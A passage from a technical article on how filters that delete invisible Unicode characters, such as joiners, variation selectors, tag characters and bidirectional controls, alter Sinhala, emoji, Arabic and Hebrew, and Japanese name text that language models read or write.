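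Bengali went through the same change on a smaller scale. Before version 4.1, released in 2005, the standard recommended storing the letter *khanda ta*, a form of "t" without a vowel, as the sequence ta, hasant, joiner. The letter now has its own code point, U+09CE, but the Unicode Consortium warns that the older form may still appear. If a filter deletes the joiner from that form, the software may draw an ordinary ta with a hasant or fuse it with the next letter.

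### Effects on language software

No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's results on the same Indic text with joiners kept and with joiners deleted. The closest evidence comes from translation into Sinhala, where missing joiners have caused visible errors.

In *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025), Thillainathan, Yuan and colleagues adapted mBART50, a multilingual translation model, to Sri Lankan government documents in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The model's tokeniser replaced every joiner with a space, which made the model's Sinhala output wrong. They fixed the fault in SentencePiece, the software used to build such tokenisers, but this could not help a model already trained without joiners. For mBART50, they wrote a program that restores the joiner in the output wherever the reduced ya or reduced ra probably belongs.

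Software can largely restore these two frequent Sinhala forms, as it can many Persian non-joiners, because the consonants around the gap usually show that a joiner belongs there. This does not work for the older Malayalam texts, where the joiner distinguishes two real words, "he" and "to him". Thillainathan and colleagues did not measure how well the restoration worked. Their best single model raised the English-to-Sinhala score from 36.11 to 36.91 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but that gain came from different training.

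In *Performance of Recent Large Language Models for a Low-Resourced Language*, Jayakody and Dias (2024) asked seven systems to translate three English texts of about 100 words each into Sinhala. Two systems left out the joiner, which they call essential for displaying Sinhala.

| System | Joiner in Sinhala output | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Present | 3.7 |
| Bing | Missing | 3.4 |
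| Llama 3 | Present | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | Present | 2.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Missing | 2.4 |
| SiTa, a university system | Present | 2.2 |

The seventh, Mistral Large, scored 0.8. Bing came second despite the missing joiners, so the reviewers evidently did not treat them as decisive. It is impossible to tell from the ratings how much the missing joiners affected the scores, because the systems also differed in vocabulary, grammar and accuracy. All the systems are from 2024, and current models are much stronger. The study shows that a system can produce readable Sinhala while consistently misspelling it, and the fault may have little effect on a rating of overall quality.

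Some evaluation methods hide such faults. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) tests how well models correct errors in scanned Devanagari text. It deletes both joiners from every model's output before scoring because some models inserted them where they did not belong. This keeps stray joiners from counting as spelling errors, but it also gives a model that omits a necessary joiner the same score as one that keeps it.

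Developers who work specifically on Sinhala tend to keep the joiner. The researchers in *HelaBERT* (2026) removed other invisible characters from the training text of their Sinhala language model but retained both joiners so that fused letters would display correctly. *Separate Before You Compress* (2026), a paper on tokenisers, goes further and writes the joiner into its definition of a Sinhala syllable. For syllables that begin with a consonant, the pattern is:

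```
C (H Z? C)* (P | H)? M?
```

C is a consonant, H a virama, Z a joiner, P a vowel sign and M a final modifier such as the nasal sign in "Lanka". A question mark makes an item optional, and an asterisk lets the group before it occur any number of times, including none. The "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" matches the pattern as C H Z C P, so a tokeniser that follows the pattern can treat it as one unit instead of splitting it at the invisible joiner. Because the joiner is optional in the pattern, the damaged spelling without it also matches, as C H C P. A program that checks only for valid syllables would therefore accept text from which a filter had deleted every joiner.

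## Joiners and selectors in emoji

Emoji use the same joiner as Sinhala and older Malayalam text. A joiner between two emoji signals that software should draw them as a single picture if the font has one. A family picked from a phone's emoji palette looks like one small image, but the phone stores it as several characters. Under the Unicode Consortium's technical standard *Unicode Emoji* (2026), software should treat the whole sequence as one unit, so the cursor doesn't stop inside it and a line doesn't break there.

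### Joiner sequences

The family emoji with a man, a woman and a girl has five code points. Three are the people's individual emoji, and two are joiners. The table shows what remains of this and other sequences after the one-line Python filter deletes the joiners and variation selectors.

| Emoji | Stored code points | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Family: man, woman, girl | 1F468 200D 1F469 200D 1F467 | A man, a woman and a girl |
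| Woman astronaut | 1F469 200D 1F680 | A woman and a rocket |
| Man detective | 1F575 FE0F 200D 2642 FE0F | A detective and a male sign |
| Rainbow flag | 1F3F3 FE0F 200D 1F308 | A white flag and a rainbow |
| Black cat | 1F408 200D 2B1B | A cat and a black square |
| Runner facing right | 1F3C3 200D 27A1 FE0F | A runner and an arrow |

Most professions follow the astronaut's pattern of a man or woman, a joiner and an object that stands for the job. A gender-neutral version starts with the character for an adult. Activities such as running usually follow the detective's pattern of a neutral figure, a joiner and a male or female sign. Joiners also attach hair colours and styles to people.

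A skin tone is a visible character that follows a person emoji directly, without a joiner, and appears as a colour swatch if the font can't combine the two. A filter for invisible characters therefore keeps the skin tone but removes the joiner before the rocket, so a woman astronaut with dark skin becomes a woman with dark skin followed by a rocket.

Joiner sequences let the Unicode Consortium add emoji without adding characters. Emoji 4.0 added hundreds of emoji in 2016, most of them gendered versions of existing emoji of people, without any new code points (Broni, 2026, *10 Years of Emoji Gender Sequences*).

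The Consortium keeps a list of emoji that it recommends for general interchange, meaning that it intends platforms to support them widely. The list counts each sequence as one emoji. Emojipedia's *What's New In Unicode 17.0* gives a total of 3,953 for that version. Version 18.0 added 19, according to Broni's *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (2026), bringing the total to 3,972. The 19 are nine single characters and ten skin-tone versions of two of them, so none contains a joiner. Roughly 1,600 of the 3,972 emoji, or two in five, contain a joiner.

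Combinations account for most of that share. The runner can be neutral, male or female, and each comes in a default colour and five skin tones, which makes 18 emoji. Each of the 18 also has a right-facing version. Of these 36 runners, only the six neutral ones without a fixed direction have no joiner. But the share of the list does not show how often people use these emoji. A thumbs-up or a laughing face needs no joiner, and a message full of them would pass through the filter unchanged.

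### The argument from fallback

If a phone has no picture for a sequence, it ignores the joiners and shows the separate emoji, the same result the filter produces. So the Unicode Consortium tells developers to define a sequence only if the separate emoji would also make sense to the recipient. A defender of blanket stripping can reasonably argue that the Consortium designed these sequences to still make sense without the joiners.

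An older phone may show a family emoji as three separate people, but the joiners are still in the stored message, so a newer phone shows the family again when someone forwards it. Once a filter strips the joiners, a model that repeats or translates the message can return only three separate people, unless it guesses that they belonged together.

Software can often restore missing joiners in Sinhala, but not in emoji. Without joiners, a man, a woman and a girl in a row may be a family or three people the writer listed separately. Likewise, a runner followed by an arrow may be a single emoji of a runner facing that way or two separate emoji.

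The joined picture can also show less detail than its parts. The Consortium encourages companies to draw families as generic silhouettes and lets them treat a gendered family like the neutral one. A phone that follows this advice shows a plain family symbol for the joined sequence, but a man, a woman and a girl if the joiners are stripped.

### Text style and emoji style

Many symbols, including the pencil (U+270F) and the heart (U+2764), were in Unicode before phones had emoji. These two were originally plain symbols that took the colour of the surrounding text, but many programs now draw them as coloured pictures. A writer can choose the style by adding a variation selector after the symbol. U+FE0F requests the coloured emoji style, and U+FE0E requests the plain text style.

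Without a selector, the style depends on the symbol's default and on where the text appears. The Consortium describes the typical behaviour.

| Where the text appears | Symbol with a text default, such as the pencil | Symbol with an emoji default |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or technical documents | Plain | Plain |
| Web pages | Plain | Coloured |
| Texting and chats | Coloured | Coloured |

Deleting U+FE0F from a pencil emoji makes no visible difference in most chats but turns the pencil into a plain symbol on a web page. Deleting U+FE0E in a chat turns a symbol that the writer wanted plain into a coloured picture. The symbol still means the same thing, so the damage is cosmetic for a model that summarises or translates the message.

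The Consortium advises against adding either selector to existing text unless the user explicitly asks, because the selectors record what the writer intended when typing. This advice also covers adding selectors back after stripping them.

Deleting a selector sometimes repairs a sequence. Some older text has U+FE0F between a victory hand and its skin tone, contrary to the standard. Software should ignore the misplaced selector, and a filter that deletes it leaves the recommended form. Ordinary text processing can also misplace selectors, so a stray one is not proof of an attack. For example, the emoji for a circled capital M consists of U+24C2 and U+FE0F. If a program converts the text to lower case, the letter becomes U+24DC, which has no emoji style, and the remaining selector has no effect.

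A filter that removes variation selectors but keeps joiners can merge emoji that the writer kept separate. According to the standard, a text-style selector on any part of a joiner sequence breaks the sequence into separate images. If the filter removes that selector, software may draw the sequence as a single image.

### Keycaps

The emoji that looks like a telephone key with a 1 on it begins with an ordinary digit.

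| Code point | Character | After deletion of selectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0031 | The digit 1 | Kept |
| FE0F | Emoji-style selector | Deleted |
| 20E3 | A mark that draws a key around the character before it | Kept |

There are twelve keycap emoji, for the ten digits, the hash sign and the asterisk. Deleting the variation selector from one leaves the digit or symbol and the mark that surrounds it. Depending on the font, the reader may see a plain digit in a box or a digit next to an empty box. A numbered list written with keycaps keeps its numbers, so a model can still tell the first step from the second.

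### Flags

Most national flags contain no invisible characters. They consist of two regional indicators, special letters that spell a country code, such as C and A for Canada. The filter leaves these letters in place, and software that has no flag to show displays the letters themselves.

England, Scotland and Wales have no country codes of their own in this system, so their flags use tag characters instead. Tag characters (U+E0020 to U+E007E) are invisible copies of ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by five tags that spell a region code and a final tag that ends the sequence.

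| Code point | Character |
|---|---|
| 1F3F4 | Black flag |
| E0067 E0062 | Tags g and b, for Great Britain |
| E0073 E0063 E0074 | Tags s, c and t, for Scotland |
| E007F | Cancel tag, which ends the sequence |

Only one of these seven code points is visible. The one-line Python filter leaves the flag intact because its ranges don't include tag characters, but a filter that also deletes tags reduces it to a black flag. The same happens to the flags of England and Wales, which use the codes "gbeng" and "gbwls". Stripping the joiners from a sequence leaves its separate parts in place, but stripping the tags removes the code that identifies the country.

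Under the standard, devices that support tag sequences but have no picture for a particular flag should avoid this confusion by showing the black flag with a missing-image mark. Software that does not support tags shows only the black flag, the same result as filtering.

Deleting tags is nonetheless easier to justify than deleting joiners, because tags copy ordinary English characters one for one, so an attacker can write whole sentences in them. A developer who keeps every tag accepts that risk for the sake of three recommended flags. The standard also defines codes for other regions, such as California, Ontario and Normandy, but doesn't recommend their flags for general use.

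### When the message changes

A reader or a model can usually still work out the meaning from the separate emoji that remain. For example, a woman and a rocket after "She wants to be an astronaut" are easy to understand, and so are a cat and a black square in place of a black cat.

The damage is greater when the emoji carries information that the surrounding words do not. If a message gives a football score as the flag of Scotland, "2–1" and the flag of England, a filter that deletes the tags leaves two identical black flags, and readers cannot tell who won.

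An emoji can also be the entire reply. The recommended list has included a head shaking from side to side, which people use for "no", since version 15.1, released in 2023. Its code points are 1F642 200D 2194 FE0F (a slightly smiling face, a joiner, a two-way arrow and a selector). Stripping the joiner and selector leaves a smiling face and an arrow, which a model could easily take for a yes in reply to "Are you coming tonight?" The phoenix, from the same version, is a bird joined to a flame. Without the joiner, a message that uses it to mean recovery may be read as being about a bird and a fire.

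Stripping joiners also splits the rainbow flag into a white flag and a rainbow. A white flag on its own commonly means surrender, so the split can make the mood of a post harder for a model to classify, though the adjacent rainbow makes the original fairly easy to guess.

Stripping joiners can also change counts. If each household in a group chat posts one emoji to say it is coming, a family-of-three emoji counts as one before stripping and as three afterwards. A model that counts the emoji would then report too many households, although every visible character is still there.

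### Complete and incomplete forms

A filter that spares the joiners in known emoji has to recognize several forms, because the same emoji can be stored in more than one way. The man detective has two places for a selector, since both the detective and the male sign are plain symbols by default. Older software sometimes omitted one or both selectors. The standard calls a character qualified if it has the emoji style by default, has U+FE0F after it or is the first character of a skin-tone sequence, and it classifies the whole sequence on that basis.

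| Code points for man detective | Status |
|---|---|
| 1F575 FE0F 200D 2642 FE0F | Fully qualified |
| 1F575 FE0F 200D 2642 | Minimally qualified: only the first character is qualified |
| 1F575 200D 2642 FE0F | Unqualified: the first character is not qualified |
| 1F575 200D 2642 | Unqualified |

The Unicode Consortium wants keyboards to produce only the first form but allows software to display the other three the same way. A reader may therefore see the same detective for all four, even though a program that compares code points treats them as different strings.

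The Consortium's data file of joiner sequences contains the fully qualified forms. A filter that deletes every joiner outside those listed sequences will split legitimate emoji that lack a selector. The Consortium's test file is a better basis for comparison. According to its introductory comments, the minimally qualified and unqualified entries cover every case where a recommended emoji lacks one or more emoji-style selectors.

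A filter that deletes all selectors before checking joiners against the fully qualified list will not match the man detective, the rainbow flag or any other sequence that should contain a selector, so it will delete their joiners too. A developer can avoid this by removing U+FE0F from temporary copies of the text and the list, comparing the copies and leaving the original text unchanged.

Even a complete list from the Consortium omits some emoji that phones display. Emojipedia's *Emoji ZWJ Sequence* marks sequences that at least one major platform supports but the Consortium does not recommend. Android (2017) kept its own additional file for compatibility with earlier systems, with entries such as light-skinned women wrestling. The Consortium has since recommended skin tones for the wrestling emoji.

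A list also goes out of date. The Unicode Consortium's proposal for runners, walkers and other people facing right added 108 sequences, each with a joiner. They entered the recommended list with version 15.1, so a filter with an older copy would split each one into a person and an arrow. The developer would have to update the list with each new version or accept joiners between any two emoji, which would let through combinations that no platform draws.

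## Directional characters in Arabic and Hebrew text

Directional characters change the order in which the text of a line appears on screen. A line of Arabic or Hebrew often contains numbers and English names, which run left to right. Software works out the order with the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium (2025) publishes as an annex to the Unicode Standard. The algorithm orders most lines correctly, and writers use directional characters to correct the rest.

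Deleting directional characters leaves every letter and digit in its stored order but can change the order in which they are displayed. A reader may then see a scrambled phone number or two company names swapped. A language model reads the stored text, so it usually loses less information from this deletion than from the removal of joiners in Persian or Sinhala.

### How software orders a line

The Consortium uses capitals to stand for Arabic and Hebrew letters and lowercase for English letters, so that readers who don't know the scripts can compare stored and displayed order. An Arabic word stored as WATER appears as RETAW.

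The algorithm sorts ordinary characters into three types.

| Type | Typical members | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Letters | Fixed by the script |
| Weak | Most digits, and signs that occur in numbers, such as plus, minus and colon | Digits run left to right within a number, but the number's place in the line depends on the text around it |
| Neutral | Spaces, brackets and much other punctuation | Taken from the neighbours |

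The edition for version 18.0 (Unicode Consortium, 2026) adds that the digits of some scripts are strong, so a programmer has to look up each character's type.

In outline, the software then works through four steps:

1. It finds the paragraph direction. A web page or an app can set this outright. Otherwise the first strong character decides it.
2. It places the numbers. A number after English text joins that text. A number after Arabic or Hebrew text takes its place in the right-to-left sequence.
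3. It places the neutral characters. If the text on both sides runs the same way, they follow it, and if the two sides differ, they take the paragraph direction. Numbers that haven't joined English text count as right-to-left neighbours.
4. It draws the line, reversing the right-to-left stretches.

The Consortium shows the weak point of the third step with an Arabic quotation in an English sentence.

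```
Stored      he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.
Displayed   he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.
```

The exclamation mark comes after an Arabic letter, and the next letter, after some more punctuation, is English. Because the two letters run in different directions, the mark takes the paragraph's left-to-right direction and appears to the right of the Arabic words. An Arabic reader starts at the right and so sees the exclamation mark before the sentence it should end.

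### What the marks do

The left-to-right mark (LRM, U+200E), right-to-left mark (RLM, U+200F) and Arabic letter mark (ALM, U+061C) act like invisible letters. ALM differs from RLM in that digits after it behave as they do after an Arabic letter. If a right-to-left quotation ends in an exclamation mark that appears at the wrong end, typing RLM after it puts right-to-left characters on both sides and moves it to the correct end.

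```
Stored      he said "I NEED WATER![RLM]", and expired.
Displayed   he said "!RETAW DEEN I", and expired.
```

Deleting that RLM only misplaces a punctuation mark, but deleting other marks can change the meaning of a sentence. In *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text*, the web standards body W3C gives an English sentence that lists the Arabic names of Egypt, Bahrain and Kuwait "respectively". Because the comma between the first two names has Arabic on both sides, software treats them as one Arabic phrase and shows Bahrain to the left of Egypt. An English reader who matches the names to the countries from left to right gets both wrong. An LRM after the name of Egypt prevents this.

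Programs insert marks too. The Consortium describes a website that builds its menu by putting a dash between translated items. If an Arabic or Hebrew translation keeps the English words "programs" and "business" on either side of a dash, the items "advertising programs" and "business solutions" appear as "advertising business" and "programs solutions". The Consortium recommends including an RLM in every separator, so the website's text may contain many marks that no one typed. Most of them have no visible effect unless an English word appears beside them.

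### Phone numbers

Phone numbers can display incorrectly because the algorithm treats each one as several numbers with punctuation between them. The result also depends on whether the preceding word is Hebrew or Arabic. The Consortium's rules produce the following displays for ordinary European digits.

| Stored number | Displayed after a Hebrew word | Displayed after an Arabic word |
|---|---|---|
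| 10:30 | 10:30 | 10:30 |
| 555-1234 | 555-1234 | 1234-555 |
| 27 63 84 | 84 63 27 | 84 63 27 |

In right-to-left text, two numbers separated by a colon always stay in left-to-right order. Numbers separated by a hyphen stay in that order after Hebrew but not after Arabic, because Arabic letters change the bidirectional type of the digits that follow. Numbers separated by an ordinary space always run from right to left, like words.

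Mansour (2023), in *Left-to-right directionality in Arabic numeric expressions*, applies this to an international number.

```
Stored      TELEPHONE +33 (0)4 27 63 84 15
Displayed   15 84 63 27 4(0) 33+ ENOHPELET
```

Arabic readers read numbers from left to right, so they would take 15 as the start of the number. The mistake is hard to notice in a country where local numbers also consist of pairs of digits, because every group is intact.

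The request *Always set phone numbers to left-to-right*, filed with the developers of the GNOME Linux desktop, proposes putting an LRM before every phone number. Mansour warns that this may not be enough, and under the algorithm's rules the result depends on the digits. European and Persian digits after an LRM take its direction, as do the spaces between them. Unicode's Arabic-Indic digits, used in much of the Arab world, do not, so their groups still appear in reverse order.

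Mansour's remedy is a left-to-right override, which forces every character in a stretch of text to run from left to right. This is an ordinary use of the character that security advice most often treats as suspicious. A filter that deletes overrides will make the groups of such a number appear in reverse order.

### Embeddings, overrides and isolates

A mark can correct the placement of a neighbouring comma or number, but it can't set the direction of a whole phrase. Paired controls can do this, which is necessary when, for example, an English sentence quotes an Arabic book title that contains an English word.

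| Kind | Opening characters | Effect on the text inside | Closing character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | LRE U+202A, RLE U+202B | Sets the direction, but the phrase still affects the text around it | PDF U+202C |
| Override | LRO U+202D, RLO U+202E | Forces every character to run one way | PDF U+202C |
| Isolate | LRI U+2066, RLI U+2067, FSI U+2068 | Sets the direction and separates the phrase from the text around it | PDI U+2069 |

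In the names of the opening characters, LR means left to right and RL means right to left. FSI (first strong isolate) takes its direction from the first strong character inside it.

The Consortium now recommends isolates over embeddings, as long as the target software supports them, and explains why with a book and its price.

```
Stored           it is called "[RLE]AN INTRODUCTION TO java[PDF]" - $19.95 in hardcover.
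With embedding   it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.
With isolate     it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover.
```

The embedding affects the text around it like a right-to-left letter, so the price after it attaches to the title and moves to the far side. An isolate affects the surrounding text only as a neutral character would, so the price stays where the writer put it. Before isolates existed, programmers worked around the problem by adding a mark after every PDF, according to *RTL and BiDi text handling in general*, a guide for developers of terminal programs. Unicode added isolates in version 6.3, released in 2013, and left the embeddings unchanged because older documents relied on them. Older and newer text therefore use different characters for the same purpose, and a filter has to handle both.

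FSI suits software that fills in templates, such as a restaurant site that prints a name, a dash and the number of reviews without knowing whether the name is in English or Hebrew. W3C's *Inline markup and bidirectional text in HTML* uses this example and recommends an HTML element that has the same effect. The W3C prefers markup to invisible characters because authors can see it. But markup isn't available in page titles, tooltips or plain-text formats such as CSV tables and WebVTT subtitles, so the invisible characters are the only option there.

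### The YouTube and Google sentence

The Unicode Consortium's standard on source code contains an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". The company names are in English letters and the words between them are in Arabic. The sentence begins with U+202B (RLE) and ends with U+202C (PDF).

To draw the text, software gives every character a level, even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. It then reverses stretches of characters, starting with the highest level. In a left-to-right paragraph without the two invisible characters, only the Arabic words have an odd level.

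```
Stored      youtube IS A SUBSIDIARY OF google
Levels      0       1                  0
Displayed   youtube FO YRAIDISBUS A SI google
```

An Arabic reader starts at the right and reads "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". The embedding raises the characters' bidi levels, and the software reorders the text in two passes.

```
Stored                    [RLE]youtube IS A SUBSIDIARY OF google[PDF]
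Levels                         2       1                  2
After reversing level 2        ebutuoy IS A SUBSIDIARY OF elgoog
After reversing levels 1-2     google FO YRAIDISBUS A SI youtube
```

YouTube now appears at the right, where the reader begins, and the sentence reads as its author intended. If a filter deletes both invisible characters, the display returns to the earlier version, which is grammatical but false, and readers see no sign that anything is missing.

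Software could avoid this by setting the paragraph to right-to-left, but it would first have to recognise the sentence as Arabic. The usual method, which takes the direction from the first strong character, fails because that character is the Y of YouTube. Counting letters also fails, since the sentence has thirteen Latin letters and ten Arabic ones. A person who reads Arabic would recognise the language at once, and so would a language model, but mail programs and chat windows commonly rely on simple rules.

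Replacing the invisible characters with visible codes does not help the reader either. The Consortium warns that an editor showing a marker for each invisible character must also keep the character's effect. Otherwise the sentence again reads as if Google were the subsidiary.

### When one half of a pair is missing

Blanket stripping removes both halves of every pair, so the damage stays near the phrase that the pair enclosed. Removing only one half can do more harm, for example if the quotation about water had been in an isolate and a program that shortens messages or a badly written filter had deleted only the closing PDI.

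```
Stored      he said "[RLI]I NEED WATER!", and expired.
Displayed   he said ".and expired ,"!RETAW DEEN I
```

The isolate now runs to the end of the paragraph and includes the rest of the English sentence. The sentence's closing words appear before the quotation, with their full stop in front of them. If an application adds its own text to the same paragraph, such as a date or the name of the next sender, that text moves too.

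A leftover closing character is usually harmless, because the algorithm ignores a PDF or PDI that has nothing to close. It can cause errors when pairs are nested. For example, an Arabic message enclosed in an embedding might give a phone number in an override and then add the sentence about YouTube and Google. A cautious developer might delete only the two override characters, U+202D and U+202E. The PDF that closed the override then closes the embedding instead. The text after the phone number falls back to left-to-right order, and the company names swap places, even though the filter removed nothing from that sentence.

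An isolate around the message would have prevented this, because a PDF can't close an isolate. A developer who wants to remove overrides but keep other controls therefore has to delete each opening character together with its matching closing one.

### What a model loses

The Consortium says that directional characters exist only to influence display and that software should ignore them when it compares text, finds word boundaries or interprets numbers, which gives developers a reason to delete them. A model that receives the sentence about YouTube without its embedding still gets YouTube first, Google last and the Arabic words in the right order. It can summarise or translate the sentence correctly, and it can dial the French phone number. Deleting directional characters does not merge two words, as deleting a joiner can in Persian, or change a word's spelling, as it can in Sinhala.

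Stripping these characters becomes a problem when a question concerns what a person sees. A user may ask why an email describes Google as a subsidiary of YouTube when the stored text does not. If the directional embedding were still in place, the model could at least infer that the sender had set the text direction and that the user's mail program had ignored or lost it.

People can also use overrides to deliberately make displayed text differ from stored text. If someone stores "olleh" inside a right-to-left override, readers see "hello". If a filter deletes the override, the model receives "olleh" with no sign that readers saw "hello". Attackers can use overrides in the same way to make program code look harmless to a reviewer. Deleting the override from the model's copy makes the stored order clear, but it also removes the evidence that someone disguised it.

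Some text is already wrong in storage, whatever the filter does. On a support forum for a website translation tool, chrisB-62 (2023), in *phone numbers are reversed in arabic and apparently they shouldnt be*, describes a site whose phone numbers appeared reversed in the Arabic version. The site's owner typed one of them backwards so that it would look right. Visitors could read that number, but a model that reads the page's text gets the groups in the wrong order. The Unicode Consortium reports that people without easy access to marks similarly typed an opening bracket in place of a closing one because it looked correct on their screens. Stripping marks from text that people will see again can indirectly cause the same problem, because a writer whose LRM keeps disappearing may end up reversing the number by hand.

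Nobody seems to have published a test of how a model's answers change when a filter removes directional characters. The nearest work, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), concerns people who read a model's output. It studies classifiers that detect hate speech and offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, and how explanations from SHAP and LIME appear on screen. These two methods estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's decision. A moderator who reviews a flagged post needs to see the highlighted words in the order the author wrote them. The study uses Hebrew as a control because its letters do not join, which helps separate mistakes of order from broken letter shapes. It illustrates that a classifier can process a post properly while the person checking its decision sees a jumbled explanation, though it does not measure the effect of stripping.

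### Where people meet the damage

When a user asks an assistant to correct a letter written in Arabic and pastes the answer into an email, the email contains the directional characters the model put in its reply. If the input filter deleted the originals, the model has to infer where they belong. It can do this for a phone number, since the format shows where the number begins. Punctuation between two languages is harder to place, because only the writer may know whether an exclamation mark belonged to the Arabic title or to the English sentence around it.

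Text can also lose its direction when someone copies a sentence from a web page as plain text, because the page may hold the direction in markup. The Unicode Consortium says that software should insert the equivalent invisible characters when this happens, but notes that programs generally don't. Many documents that reach a model as text extracted from a web page have therefore lost their direction before any filter sees them. This weakens the case against stripping for text that only the model will read. For text that will return to a person, the remaining marks may be the only record of direction. The Consortium makes a similar point about code and comments quoted in emails, error messages and lists of changes, because the programs that display the quoted text have no information about its structure.

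Stripping does the most damage to saved files when a model edits them directly. An agent asked to fix one spelling mistake in a file of Hebrew subtitles might read a filtered copy and write the whole file back, deleting every directional mark. The words would still be correct, and a check that ignores invisible characters would show only the spelling change, but full stops would appear at the wrong end of the line in scenes the agent had no reason to edit. If the agent instead tries to replace only the line with the mistake, it may not find that line, because the filtered copy doesn't match the file.

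## Variation selectors for Chinese and Japanese characters

A variation selector after a Chinese or Japanese character specifies a small detail of the character's shape, such as whether a stroke is level or slanting. If a filter deletes the selector, the text keeps its meaning, but a person's name may lose the form used in official records.

### One code point for several shapes

Unicode calls Chinese characters ideographs. Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers draw many of them slightly differently. Under a policy called unification, shapes that count as the same character share one code point, and the font determines which shape a reader sees. Weblio's *Variation Selector*, an entry on a Japanese reference site, traces the policy to Unicode's original 16-bit design, whose 65,536 code points could not hold a separate set of ideographs for each language.

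Unification seldom causes trouble, because readers recognise a character in any of its usual shapes. *Unicode Ideographic Variation Database* (Lunde, 2026) gives an exception, a Japanese sentence about a Ms. Ashida from the town of Ashiya. Both names contain the ideograph 芦 (U+82A6), "reed", which has at least six acceptable shapes. Any of them suits her surname, but writers customarily use an older shape for the town. A font normally draws the character the same way in both names.

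Plain text cannot record a font change, so the writer has to distinguish the two shapes in the character codes. If a shape has no code point of its own, only a variation sequence can do this, as Yamamoto (2024) of Adobe pointed out on a W3C mailing list.

### Who needs a particular shape

Japanese naming rules sometimes distinguish between shapes that Unicode encodes as the same character. Parents may choose a child's name only from an official list of characters. Yasuoka and Yasuoka's *Mismatches between Japan's Kanji for Names and Kanji Codes* gives the example of 祁 (U+7941), whose left-hand part has an older and a newer form, only one of which the rules allow in a child's name. Officials are not always so strict. In 2005 the Justice Ministry decided that they could treat two shapes of 龍, "dragon", as only a difference in design.

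The limits on characters for children's names date from 1948. According to Japan's Digital Agency (2025), they did not apply to surnames or to the names of people born earlier, so many unusual shapes remain in the registers. Some began as writing or copying mistakes, and others were deliberate. Kusunoki (2025) observes in *Introduction to Japanese Character Codes* that people regard such shapes as part of their identity, even those that began as mistakes.

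An editor of an old text may want to record the character shape that a particular printing used, even though a modern reader would understand the sentence just as well without it.

### The Ideographic Variation Database

The Unicode Consortium lets companies, governments and other organisations register their own collections of character shapes in the Ideographic Variation Database. Each entry is a sequence of two code points, an ideograph and a selector from U+E0100 to U+E01EF, and stands for one shape or a narrow range of shapes.

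Lunde describes the registration procedure:

1. An organisation publishes a description of its collection, and the public has at least 90 days to comment.
2. The organisation publishes the shapes it wants to register, with another review period of at least 90 days. The two periods may overlap.
3. The registrar assigns a selector to each shape and adds the sequences to the database.

A selector has no fixed meaning. U+E0100 can specify the left side of one ideograph and the right side of another. The range has 240 selectors, so an ideograph can have up to 240 registered sequences before the Consortium needs to add more.

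Entries in the database are permanent, so a document that uses a registered sequence keeps its meaning. Lunde advises against using unregistered sequences in text that people exchange. A filter could consult the published database before deleting a selector.

The Unicode Consortium's *Ideographic Variation Database* lists six collections in the current version, dated August 3, 2026.

| Collection | Sequences | First registered | Main use |
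|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe-Japan1 | 14,684 | 2007 | Shapes in Adobe's glyph set for Japanese fonts |
| Hanyo-Denshi | 13,045 | 2010 | An earlier Japanese government project |
| Moji_Joho | 11,392 | 2014 | Japanese government records |
| CAAPH | 198 | 2025 | Cultural heritage |
| MSARG | 154 | 2016 | Government of Macao |
| KRName | 36 | 2017 | Korean names |

The counts add up to 39,509, but Moji_Joho shares 9,866 sequences with Hanyo-Denshi, according to the Unicode Consortium's *The Moji_Joho IVD Collection*. That leaves at most 29,643 different sequences.

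The two Japanese government collections differ in purpose. An essay on a W3C mailing list, by someone who worked on registering Moji_Joho, describes Hanyo-Denshi as closer to academic research and Moji_Joho as a practical tool for local government. It uses the "dragon" character in the author's given name as an example. Hanyo-Denshi has eleven sequences for this character and Moji_Joho has six, five of them shared, so the two collections together have twelve ways to specify it.

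### The surname Watanabe

The surname Watanabe usually begins with 渡 (U+6E21). Its second character has a modern form and two older ones, which differ enough to have separate code points. The older forms also have many variants with smaller differences. The last row of the table shows one of these variants, using the code points given by Hakamada (2025), of the technology company NEC.

| Second character | Stored name | After deletion of selectors |
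|---|---|---|
| 辺, the modern form | 6E21 8FBA | Unchanged |
| 邉, an older form | 6E21 9089 | Unchanged |
| 邊, another older form | 6E21 908A | Unchanged |
| 邊 in one registered shape | 6E21 908A E0109 | 6E21 908A |

Blanket stripping merges only the registered variants of a single code point, so spellings of the surname Watanabe with 辺, 邉 and 邊 remain distinct.

In most software, the exact shape of 邊 without a selector depends on the font. Japanese government records can be stricter, because the Moji_Joho character set, as Hakamada explains, ties even the bare code point to one particular shape. If a filter deletes the selector from a name in such a record, the remaining character specifies a different shape, and nothing shows that anything is missing.

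Deleting the selector also shortens the stored name. In UTF-8, 邊 takes three bytes alone and seven with its selector. Hakamada recommends that developers test fields with a length limit, because a name can reach a limit counted in code points or bytes sooner than one counted in visible characters.

### Compatibility ideographs and Mongolian letters

Some older national character sets gave separate codes to two shapes of the same ideograph. Unicode kept the distinction so that text could be converted to Unicode and back without loss, and it calls the extra characters compatibility ideographs. For example, 神 ("god", used in the name of the city of Kobe) is U+795E, and an older shape with a different left-hand part is U+FA19. Yasuoka and Yasuoka's list of characters for children's names contains both shapes, and each has its own number in the official character set for family registers.

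The older shape of 神 has its own code point, U+FA19, but the standard defines it as equivalent to U+795E. Many programs normalise text, converting equivalent sequences to one form so that comparisons work. This replaces U+FA19 with U+795E and loses the older shape. To prevent this, the Unicode Consortium defined a standardised variation sequence for each of the 1,002 compatibility ideographs. The sequence for the older shape is U+795E U+FE00, which normalisation leaves unchanged.

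The one-line Python filter has the opposite effect on the two spellings.

| Stored code points | After normalisation | After deletion of selectors | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA19 | 795E | FA19 | 795E |
| 795E FE00 | 795E FE00 | 795E | 795E |

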